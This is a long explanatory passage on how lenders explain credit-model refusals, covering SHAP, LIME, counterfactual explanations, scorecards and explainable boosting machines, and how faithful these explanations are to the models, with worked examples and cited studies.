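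Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, trained boosted trees on part of each, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained 400 refusals per set by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked those most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted them together. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32% of these applicants.

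Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew the true risk formula and could also substitute it for the trained model while keeping the comparison group fixed. This changed the leading reason in only about 7% of cases, so in this experiment the choice of comparison group affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did. Real portfolios may be more or less sensitive than the simulated data.

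One of their cases, a person with a seriously late account who was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit, closely resembles the invented applicant. The randomly chosen references also used 53% of their limits on average, so late payment accounted for more than the whole gap and card use made a slightly negative contribution. The similar references had all paid late at some time but used only 27% of their limits, and card use became the main reason in that comparison. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large.

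Nair and colleagues describe several ways to choose a reference. Lenders commonly use an applicant with near-ideal values for every input, though Nair and colleagues think the median or another percentile is more reasonable. Lenders could also use the nearest point at which the applicant would pass. That is most useful to her, but it gives every applicant a different standard. In their demonstration, Nair and colleagues use the 75th percentile of each input, which gives a PD of 1.6%, compared with a cut-off of 25%.

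In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that a reference for an adverse action notice should lie much closer to the cut-off. The notice explains where the applicant fell short of approval, which is a lower standard than excellence. They note that one of the two methods in Regulation B's commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The argument is persuasive but does not fully settle which reference to use, because both groups in Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment had only just passed and they still produced different leading reasons for almost a third of applicants. A lender that follows this advice also has to say which narrowly approved applicants it uses for comparison, and to set that rule before it sees the reasons.

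### How SHAP gets its numbers

The full calculation takes eight runs of the model for three inputs, and each additional input doubles that number. With 30 inputs, it takes about a billion runs for each applicant. Nair and colleagues consider it manageable up to about 20 inputs.

Tree models allow an exact shortcut for computing Shapley values. If every route through a tree has at most ten questions, each route can involve at most ten inputs, however many the model has. The TreeSHAP algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all possible input sets would reach each end point. It tracks sets of different sizes separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. Boosted-tree models add up the results of their trees, so the algorithm can add up the attributions as well. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees,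 each ten questions deep, with 100 inputs, in 0.08 seconds.

Neural networks have no such branches to follow, so lenders usually have to estimate the values by sampling. One way is to draw some of the possible orders at random and average each input's contributions over them. If a lender draws just two orders in the three-input example, M has a one-in-four chance of coming before U in both. Card use would then get 10 points and the missed payment 6, which reverses their true ranking. Drawing more orders makes this error less likely.

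Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, samples sets of inputs instead of orders. It runs the model on each set and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* suggests about 2,000 samples for a model with 25 inputs and at least 10,000 for one with 100.

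### What counts as an absent input

A credit model generally needs a value for every input, so in the worked example, treating the missed payment as "absent" meant giving the model the reference applicant's clean record instead. Nair and colleagues use this method, called Baseline Shapley. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, treats an absent input as unknown and averages the model's output over the values that input might have. It starts from the average output for a population, so it explains why an applicant scored worse than average, which is slightly different from explaining why she failed to qualify.

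The observational method of averaging draws the unknown values from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already known, while the interventional method draws them from everyone, ignoring any link between inputs. The two methods give the same results when the inputs are unrelated, but many inputs in credit data are related, so the results can differ.

Suppose a model uses only missed payments, and assigns a probability of default (PD) of 15% to applicants who have missed one and 5% to everyone else. Half of all applicants have high card use, and 80% of them have missed a payment, compared with 20% of the rest. The average PD is therefore 10%. If an applicant has high card use and has missed a payment, how much of the 5 percentage points above average should we attribute to her card use?

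The interventional method attributes none of the increase to her card use. It ignores her card use when filling in her payment record, so the expected PD stays at 10% until the missed payment raises it to 15%. The observational method accounts for the fact that heavy card users often miss payments. Knowing only her card use raises the expected PD to 13%, and the Shapley average gives 1.5 points to card use and 3.5 to the missed payment. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, correlated inputs share the credit under this method even when the model depends on only one of them.

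Card use is not an input to the model in this example, so a US notice could not lawfully give it as a reason. This favours the interventional method for notices. But an auditor who suspects that a postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity may learn something from a method that shares attribution between related inputs.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice in their title depends on the application. In their tests, one method did better on credit risk and the other on biological discovery.

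The interventional method's own weakness is that it produces applicants who could not exist. It may combine one applicant's card balance with another's credit limit and a third's percentage of the limit used, though the first two figures determine the third. Nair and colleagues warn that the fitted model is unreliable for such combinations because they lie outside the data. Their remedy is to treat closely related inputs as one and replace them together. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with balance, limit and percentage of the limit used, but note that they did not check whether combinations across groups were plausible.

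TreeSHAP combines features of the interventional and observational methods. When a tree splits on a known input, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. When the input is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training cases that went each way. An input that no tree splits on therefore receives a value of zero, as in the interventional method. But the proportions lower down a tree come only from the training cases that reached that split, so some of the correlation between inputs still affects the result. Lundberg and colleagues present the algorithm as an estimate of the observational values, while the textbook chapter classes it with the interventional methods. An operator who reports only that it uses SHAP has therefore not fully described its method, and the chapter sensibly advises operators to document which version they run.

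### From attributions to the notice

To turn attributions into an adverse action notice, a lender first groups the inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as "late payments". It then calculates how much each factor contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. It sets aside the factors that helped the applicant, ranks the rest, and lists the top few in standard wording.

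Grouping related inputs can change which reasons a notice lists. Nair and colleagues show this with simulated credit-card data and a neural network that has ten inputs, three of which measure late payment. One refused applicant had a PD of 86%. When the inputs were treated separately, accounts at least 30 days late contributed 31% of the gap, the amount past due 29%, and length of credit history 27%. A notice with two reasons would have listed late payment twice. After grouping, late payment contributed 76% and length of credit history 30%, with a small offset from his balances, so a two-reason notice would have listed both.

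Adding up the SHAP values of the features in a group does not, in general, give the group's Shapley value. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the group's value needs a separate calculation because it replaces all the features at once. They also caution that a group does not identify which field to put in the notice. A large share for "revolving credit" may reflect a high balance, a low limit or a high proportion used, and the applicant would need to check different things in each case.

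A notice for the seriously late account might also have baffled its reader. The borrower's oldest account was over 24 years old, yet against the randomly chosen references, the length of the credit file was the second-largest reason counting against the applicant. Nair and colleagues had built their simulation so that newer files carried less risk at high card use, and the attribution correctly reflected this. The notice could lawfully have read just "length of credit history", which someone with a 24-year record would have had little chance of understanding. Nair and colleagues think lenders should prevent such results by constraining the model when they build it, so that the PD can only move in the expected direction as an input gets better or worse.

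Shanklin and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the factors with the largest Shapley shares are the "principal reasons". In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley formula gives history and card use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the card use would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's card use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

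An alternative is to rank factors by how much fixing each one alone would improve the score. This fails in the opposite case, also from Shanklin and colleagues, where a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against relying on Shapley shares without further argument, but they don't propose a replacement rule. Until a regulator or court decides, lenders can reasonably use either ranking if they say which one they use and compare the two for applicants whose inputs interact strongly.

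### LIME: a simple model near one applicant

LIME takes a different approach, which is to approximate the complex model with a simple one that need only be right for cases like the applicant's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

In words, out of a family G of simple models, LIME picks the g with the lowest total of two penalties. L measures how badly g imitates the complex model f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear models, the authors use a weighted squared error:

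L = Σ πₓ(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )², with πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Each z is an altered version of the case, and z′ is a simplified form of it that a person can read. D is the distance between the altered case and the original. The width σ sets how quickly an altered case loses influence as D grows.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Express the application in readable terms, such as "missed a payment: yes or no".
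2. Generate several thousand altered applications at random.
3. Run the complex model on each to get its PD.
4. Weight each one by its closeness to the real application.
5. Select a small number of inputs, fit a linear model to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the reasons.

The second step draws samples at random, so two runs can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this because distant samples carry little weight. Their example with 5,000 samples and a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, so a lender can easily repeat it.

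Choosing the width σ takes judgment, however many samples are drawn. Suppose LIME's altered cases are the eight mixtures of the invented applicant and the first reference applicant, and that the squared distance D² is the number of inputs changed. With a very large σ, all eight cases count equally, and the coefficients are 7 for card use, 9 for the missed payment and 1 for the short history, which happen to be the Shapley values. With σ = 1, they are about 8.4, 10.4 and 1. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach 10, 12 and 1, because only the cases that differ from hers in a single input still affect the coefficients.

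The ranking stays the same in this small example, but it might change with more interactions. The narrowest version also shows how local the explanation is. Its coefficients add up to 23, although the gap is only 17, and extending the line to the reference applicant would give her a PD of −1%.

According to the textbook chapter, there is no standard width for the neighbourhood. If it is too small, the simple model fits noise, and if it is too large, the explanation becomes closer to a description of the whole population and may mislead about this applicant. Boosted trees add another difficulty because their output changes in steps. A very small change to an applicant's card balance may not cross any step, so a narrow neighbourhood can make the balance seem irrelevant even when a slightly larger change would have altered the PD.

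Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. As a result, its coefficients need not add up to the score, and an input's coefficient can fall when the model relies on it more. LIME produces Shapley values if it uses Kernel SHAP's weights and no complexity penalty. Nair and colleagues object that a refused applicant and an approved one may be so far apart that no straight line fits the model between them. However, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the operator can calculate how well LIME's simple model fits the sampled cases and show this next to the reasons. A loan officer who sees a poor fit should disregard the reasons.

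### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that wins approval

A counterfactual explanation leaves out the division of blame and looks for a nearby application that the lender would have approved. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the approach for automated decisions in 2017. In its simplest form, the search is for the altered application x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to PD(x′) ≤ 15%

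where d measures the size of the change. It needs nothing from the model except its outputs, so a lender can carry it out without understanding how the model works.

The table of mixtures shows which single changes would get the invented applicant approved. Her PD would be 10% without the missed payment and 12% with low card use, so either change alone would be enough. With a long history and nothing else changed, it would be 21%, still well over the cut-off.

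The choice of reference point affects which reasons the applicant receives. She differed from the applicant who also had high card use only in her missed payment and short history. A notice based on that comparison would leave out card use, even though paying down her card was enough to get the loan. If the lender also listed her short history, she might wait years for an improvement that lowered her PD by one point.

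When two changes would each reverse the decision, the lender has to decide which is smaller, because the model doesn't determine that. Counting changed inputs gives a tie. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell scale each change by how much the input usually varies between people, which makes a change of 10 in one input comparable with a change of 1,000 in another. This scaling doesn't measure which change is easier for this applicant, who can pay down a card over several months but can't undo a payment that she really missed.

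The missed-payment counterfactual is still worth giving to her because, if the record is wrong, it shows her that correcting it would have been enough to change the decision. Giving both counterfactuals takes only one more sentence, and a lender that gives only the nearest one might give her the one she cannot act on or hide an error she could have had corrected.

Researchers use the word "recourse" for changes that a person can actually make to reverse a decision. Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the search to the inputs that an applicant can most easily change. A useful search also needs rules about which way an input can move, because nobody can get younger and a credit history can only grow with time. It needs rules about linked inputs too, so that lowering a card balance also lowers the percentage of the limit used. The search should include side effects as well, since opening a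 second card raises the total limit and so lowers the percentage used, but also adds an inquiry and a new account, both of which may raise the PD. Where a model penalises either of two faults, as in the case from Shanklin and colleagues, a search that tries only one change at a time will wrongly find that nothing helps an applicant who has both.

The smallest sufficient change also leaves the applicant with no margin. A search that can adjust card use continuously will stop when the PD reaches the 15% cut-off. If the lender retrains its model or lowers its cut-off before she reapplies, she may follow the advice and still be refused. If the cut-off fell to 11%, for example, even paying off the card would not be enough, because that lowers her PD only to 12%. Nair and colleagues note that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data. Lenders could base their advice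 on a PD somewhat below the cut-off and state how long the advice is valid.

### An approved applicant and a safer borrower

When a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved her if her card use had been low, anyone with access to the model can check this claim by rerunning her application with that figure changed. The result doesn't show whether lower card use would have made her less likely to default, because the model learned from comparisons between different people.

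If she pays off the card with a loan from her brother, her file will show low card use and the PD will fall to 12%. But she will owe as much as before, and her chance of getting into difficulty may not have changed. People with low card use defaulted less often in the lender's past data, but perhaps partly because they had steadier incomes, and paying off a card does not give her a steadier income. If she instead pays it off by cutting her spending, her actual risk may fall too.

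Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish the share of a score gap that an input receives from the information it adds about default. In their example, a group of applicants has a 10% chance of default, judged on everything except their card accounts. If one applicant's card data raise the estimate to 20%, the lender has learned something about her risk. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this does not describe what would happen if she reduced her balance.

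In one simulation, the explanation method attributed to card accounts an average of 0.42 of the log-odds gap between refused applicants and those who had narrowly passed. Once the lender knew the rest of the file, the same accounts added evidence of default worth only 0.19 on average. This difference isn't an error, because the two figures measure different things. Late payments and credit inquiries had already revealed much of what the lender could learn about financial stress from card use. A notice can therefore correctly state that card use lowered a score considerably, even when card use gave the lender little new information about the borrower.

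To show that following the advice makes people safer borrowers, a lender would need evidence about borrowers who changed, such as repayment records for refused applicants who paid down their credit cards and later got a loan. These records would also help the lender check its model. If many applicants learn to lower their predicted probability of default from 22% to 12% without becoming safer, people in the 12% group will default more often than the model predicts.

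## Can lenders use models that need no separate explanation?

Lenders can often use models that let them read the reasons for a refusal directly from the calculation, so they don't need SHAP or LIME and don't have to make the choices those methods involve. On two widely used loan datasets, the best of these models predicted default about as well as boosted trees. A plain scorecard sometimes predicts noticeably less well, and even when anyone can read the model, the reasons may mean little to the applicant.

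### How a lender builds a scorecard

The invented two-input scorecard charged the same amount for every missed payment. Real scorecards usually sort each input into bands first, so that a second missed payment can count for more or less than the first. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give the standard formula for a band's "weight of evidence":

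WoE = ln [ (g / G) / (b / B) ]

Here g and b are the numbers of past borrowers in the band who repaid and who defaulted, and G and B are the totals for all bands. A positive value means that the band holds a larger share of the good borrowers than of the bad ones. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans, 1,000 of which defaulted:

| Missed payments in the past year | Repaid | Defaulted | Weight of evidence | Points |
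|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 | 500 | 0.47 | +11 |
| One | 1,350 | 250 | −0.51 | −12 |
| Two or more | 450 | 250 | −1.61 | −37 |

The lender then fits a logistic regression to the weights of evidence for all the inputs, and the regression gives each input a multiplier. If missed payments were the only input, its multiplier would be 1. Multipliers are usually smaller because inputs overlap. People who miss payments often have high card use too, and counting both in full would count the same trouble twice. The points in the table assume a multiplier of 0.8 and a scale on which every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

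To score an applicant, the lender adds up the points for her band on each input, adds a constant and compares the total with the cut-off. One missed payment lowers her score by 23 points compared with a clean record, regardless of her other inputs. The order in which inputs change doesn't affect that figure, so averaging over the possible orders with the Shapley formula also gives 23 points. The lender still has to choose the reference applicant.

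### One curve for each input

A generalised additive model keeps the addition but replaces the few bands with a curve learned from the data. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, set out the general form, which for a PD is

ln( PD / (1 − PD) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼq(xⱼ, xq)

β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and the last sum covers any pairs of inputs that the developer lets act together. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a short staircase and there are no pairs.

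The explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research, learns these curves with small decision trees. Using only the first input, it fits a tree to the model's errors so far and adds a small fraction of the result to the model. It then does the same with the next input, cycling through all the inputs for up to ten thousand rounds. Finally, it adds up each input's trees to get that input's curve. Because each tree uses only one input, unlike in ordinary boosted trees, the lender can print every curve and calculate a PD by adding the values read from them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes the explanations of individual predictions as exact.

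A curve for a single input cannot represent an effect that depends on two inputs at once. For the invented applicant with a PD of 22%, high card use and a missed payment together added 0.14 more to the log-odds than the sum of their separate effects, and only a pairwise term could capture that. Thirty inputs form 435 possible pairs, so developers keep just a few. For each of these, the lender again has to decide how to divide the shared effect between the two inputs, unless the notice names both together.

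### Constraints on direction

A monotonic constraint forces the PD to move in only one direction as an input rises and the others stay fixed. For example, more missed payments can never lower it. Without the constraint, if only a handful of past borrowers missed four payments and most of them happened to repay, the model may rate four missed payments as safer than three.

Boosted-tree software enforces the rule while it builds the trees, by rejecting splits that would break it and limiting the numbers at the ends of the branches. The method is easier to see in additive models. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses an "external risk estimate" as one input, with higher estimates meaning lower risk. An applicant gets 0.782 risk points if her estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595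 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. Everyone with an estimate also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all four conditions and gets 1.799 in total, while one with 73 meets only the last two and gets 0.269. Training is not allowed to make the points for any of the four conditions negative, so a lower estimate can never reduce the predicted risk.

Constraints would usually prevent a notice from listing a 24-year credit history as a mark against a borrower. But they set only the direction of an input's effect, so a lender that uses constrained boosted trees still needs a post hoc method to find out how much each input mattered.

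### The argument over complex models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of Chen's co-authors, made the best-known case against explaining complex models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, the operator could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of people, and nobody knows which people those are.

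This argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which imitate the model. A counterfactual reports an actual run of the model, so it can be accurate. But Rudin also objects that a correct explanation may leave out so much that it makes little sense, and this objection applies to counterfactuals.

Rudin also finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data when the inputs are meaningful and arranged in a table, as credit data mostly are. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the bigger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and fixing them. A readable model also helps people combine the score with facts outside the file. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just taken a better-paid job can see on a scorecard whether income counted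 and by how much. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses might need a black box, but says she has not found one, in financial risk or elsewhere.

The main objection to simple models is that they misjudge people and harm them as a result. For example, boosted trees can count a missed payment less against someone with a long credit record, which a scorecard normally cannot do. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that widely used scores put many consumers in the wrong risk category, especially those with low scores, and that a machine-learning score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably. This is a serious criticism of conventional scores but a weaker argument for opaque models, because the comparison is with the scores in use and not with the best additive model that someone could fit to the same data.

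Some researchers reply that post hoc methods have already solved the problem. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, trained a neural network on about 113,000 records from the lending platform Prosper and claim that SHAP and LIME make complex models as explainable as simple ones. They did not measure the explanations' stability or fidelity, so they have not answered Rudin.

Lenders are unlikely to give up much accuracy for a model that is easier to understand. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a system. Ease of understanding then affected whether people trusted and adopted it.

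### How much accuracy lenders lose

Most comparisons use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A gain of 0.01 means the model ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly. AUC measures only the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its PDs are twice as high as they should be.

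In 2018, FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran the first public test by challenging researchers to build an explainable model. It supplied 10,459 applications for credit lines secured on homes, with 23 inputs, and asked them to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen and colleagues won an award for an additive model with monotonic constraints. In their later tests, it had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.800 for boosted trees using the same banded inputs and 0.782 for boosted trees using the original inputs. The results varied by about 0.025 between test samples, so they show only that the additive model was about as accurate as the boosted trees.

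Preparing the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Grouping each input's values into bands raised the AUC of ordinary logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801. FICO had also made the task easier for simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original paper, notes that each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

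*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes another entry, a model with two rules of three conditions each, which classified 72% of cases correctly, compared with about 74% for the best models. But a rule set that answers only yes or no cannot rank applicants who get the same answer. When Chen and colleagues tested a rule-based method by Dash and colleagues, it got 71% of cases right but had an AUC of only 0.621. Such a model would be of little use to a lender that wants to set its own cut-off or vary its interest rates.

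More recent comparisons disagree about how much accuracy lenders lose by using such models. Schwartz and colleagues trained models with 87 inputs on loans that the platform Lending Club issued up to July 2015, then tested them on later loans. The AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for boosted trees and 0.674 for an explainable boosting machine. They report neither the number of loans nor a margin of error, and they did not tune the models extensively, so the closeness of the three scores is more informative than their order.

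Two other studies found larger gaps. Kanziga and colleagues found that logistic regression trailed boosted trees by 0.056 (0.719 against 0.775) on a Taiwanese dataset of 30,000 credit card accounts. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a gap of 0.058 between logistic regression (0.734) and a neural network (0.792) on 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender. The neural network therefore put almost six more pairs in every hundred in the right order, a difference that would matter to most lenders.

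These gaps show how far logistic regression falls short, and a model with flexible curves or a few pairwise terms might close much of them. Better banding alone may not be enough, because the Taiwanese scorecard already used weights of evidence. A lender therefore cannot assume that Rudin's finding holds for its own portfolio. It can test this fairly easily by fitting a scorecard, an explainable boosting machine and boosted trees to its own records and comparing them on later loans.

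Monotonic constraints seem to cost less. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, fitted boosted trees with and without constraints to five public datasets, using three software libraries:

| Data | Cases | Inputs constrained | Relative fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0 to 0.1% |
| US consumer borrowers ("Give Me Some Credit") | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
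| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% |
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% |

The German results are too imprecise to show any effect. On the Polish data, the constraints also made the predicted probabilities less accurate, raising their average squared error by about 13%. Koklev constrained most of the inputs there, and some of the true relationships may not run in one direction. For large consumer portfolios, the loss in performance looks negligible. A constrained model can also beat a traditional scorecard. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020), a study from the software company Intuit, reports a 7% advantage on another measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad.

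### Who gains and who loses

A tiny change in AUC can hide larger changes for individual borrowers. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, compared boosted trees with and without monotonic constraints on Lending Club data and found that the constraints pulled everyone's PD towards the average. Two of the researchers, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, say in an article for a general audience, *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, that the PD rose for some borrowers whom the unconstrained model had rated as low-risk, often younger people with higher incomes. The PD fell more for some borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid.

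The effect on approvals depends on where the cut-off lies. Suppose the average PD is 20% and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. If the constraints move one applicant's PD from 14% to 16%, the lender will now refuse her. Someone whose PD moves from 30% to 27% is refused either way, so the lender will approve fewer people unless it raises its cut-off.

Alcarva found that a more accurate model widened the relative gap in approval rates between groups, which complicates the claim that complex models help people whom simple ones misjudge. He divided the approval rate of a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group by that of other applicants. The ratio was 0.67 under logistic regression and 0.58 under the more accurate neural network, although neither model used sensitive attributes. Methods that correct for such gaps during training raised the ratio to about 0.85, and one corrected model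 still had an AUC of 0.765, well above that of the uncorrected logistic regression. In this portfolio, the correction affected the ratio more than the choice between a simple and a complex model did. The contrast with *Credit Scores* suggests that accuracy alone does not determine who benefits.

As a compromise, Kanziga and colleagues built a hybrid model that starts with a scorecard's probability and adds a correction from boosted trees. Its AUC of 0.776 on the Taiwanese data matched that of boosted trees alone. They call a prediction fully interpretable if the scorecard contributes at least 90% of the combined total of the two parts, and machine-driven if it contributes less than 70%. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese test cases were fully interpretable, so a lender would still need a post hoc method to explain nearly all the others.

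They also asked who receives the opaque predictions, using survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The model predicted who had a bank account, as a stand-in for who could get credit. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to receive an opaque prediction, and people with primary education or less were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling.

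The formula may explain part of this. If the scorecard gives a probability of 4% and the correction is 2 points, the scorecard's share is 67% and the prediction counts as machine-driven. If the scorecard gives 40% and the correction is the same, the share is 95%. Groups that are less likely to have an account will therefore tend to look more opaque, even if their corrections are no larger. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio favours high probabilities and suggest a version based on log-odds for future work.

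### What a readable model leaves unsettled

Being able to read a model's arithmetic does not help much when its inputs are opaque. The external risk estimate in the FICO data summarises other risk markers. A borrower can see that her estimate of 33 added 1.799 points, but not what produced the 33. If a lender gave the estimate as a reason in a notice, it would come close to telling her that her score was low. Ye and Chen's models likewise used ProsperScore, the platform's internal rating, as an input. To give a useful reason, a lender must be able to trace such an input to facts that the applicant can recognise and check.

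Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model includes both the card balance and the share of the limit used, and the two nearly always rise together. Training can make one curve steeper and the other flatter with almost no effect on the predictions. Two versions of the model might both add 1.0 to an applicant's log-odds for her card debts, but one might attribute 0.8 of that to the balance and the other only 0.2. Each explanation matches its model's calculation exactly, but the main reason on the notice depends on which version the lender happened to train. Lenders can avoid this by grouping the two inputs, as they can with Shapley values.

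Pairwise terms are also easy to misread. Schwartz and colleagues found one that added risk for applicants with small loans and high incomes, and they took it as a sign that the model defied financial sense. But the separate curves for loan size and income both ran in the expected direction, so the pairwise term may just mean that such applicants are somewhat less safe than the two curves together imply. To judge whether the model is unreasonable, a validator would have to add both curves and the pairwise term. Dropping pairwise terms is simpler, and in this case nine of them improved one accuracy measure by only 0.4%.

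A model can also have too many parts for a person to understand. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, far fewer than 87 curves, even if each curve is simple. Schwartz and colleagues found that ten inputs predicted nearly as well as all 87. Chen and colleagues instead sorted their 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and gave each group its own risk score. A validator can then check the groups first and examine in detail only those that look odd.

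The hardest problem is that many models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets, where the models' accuracy differed by no more than 3%. In one case, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a credit-scoring example in which two models made identical predictions, but one was influenced by gender and the other relied on income and tax history.

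*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that where many models predict well, a simple one is likely to be among them, so operators of high-stakes systems should use interpretable models by default. This is a good reason to look for a simple model before settling for a complex one. The lender still has to choose which simple model to use, and that choice also determines the reasons applicants will receive.

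According to *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), any single explanation is one of many equally plausible accounts and may be wrong. This is a strong objection to treating a model's reasons as facts about why people default. An adverse action notice describes only the factors the lender actually scored, so it can be accurate even if an equally good model would have scored others.

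Equally accurate models can also lead to different decisions about the same applicant. If the cut-off is a PD of 15%, an applicant with a PD of 16% under the lender's model would be refused, but she might have a PD of 14% under another model that predicts just as well overall, and be approved. A lender could find such applicants by scoring everyone with several models of similar accuracy, and then send the cases where the decisions differ to a loan officer.

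## How closely do explanations match the models they describe?

A lender that keeps a complex model has to check that the reasons it sends to applicants are the ones the model used. There is no agreed measure of a correct explanation, so validators combine partial tests. Some tests check fidelity by changing the model's inputs, and others check stability by repeating the explanation under slightly different conditions. Many published studies run neither kind of test. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) cites a review by Zafar and Wu, who found that over 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection used predictive accuracy as a stand-in for explanation quality.

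### Removing the top-ranked inputs

The most direct test is to replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and rerun the model. SHAP ranked the invented applicant's missed payment first, her card use second and her short credit history third. Replacing each in turn with the reference applicant's value lowers her PD by 12, 10 and 1 points respectively, which supports the ranking. An explanation that ranked her short history first would fail the test.

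Researchers test explanations across a portfolio using two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much accuracy the model loses when they remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how much accuracy remains when they keep only those inputs. Both should be high if the top-ranked inputs are the ones that matter.

Tests that remove inputs are hard to interpret because the model still needs some value in place of each one. Uddin and Aziz tested a boosted-tree fraud model with 431 inputs and an AUC of about 0.87. Removing the 15 inputs that SHAP ranked highest cut the AUC by 0.29, so those inputs clearly mattered. But keeping only those 15, which tests their sufficiency, left an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing. The signs of fraud may be spread over many inputs, or the model may behave oddly on transactions with 416 blanked fields because its training data contained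 none like them. The two results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Uddin and Aziz nevertheless call the tree model's explanations highly faithful, while describing a neural network's sufficiency of 0.49 as near chance.

Removing inputs one at a time also misses a penalty that either of two faults can trigger, as in the case from Shanklin and colleagues. A validator who suspects such a rule has to replace both inputs at once.

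Another version of the test, called "remove and retrain", avoids unrealistic inputs by training a new model without the top-ranked variables. But this tests a different model from the one used to refuse the applicant. If the card balance is removed, the new model can get nearly the same information from the share of the credit limit used. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so an explanation that correctly ranked the balance highly looks wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people who rely on post hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they could not retrain it.

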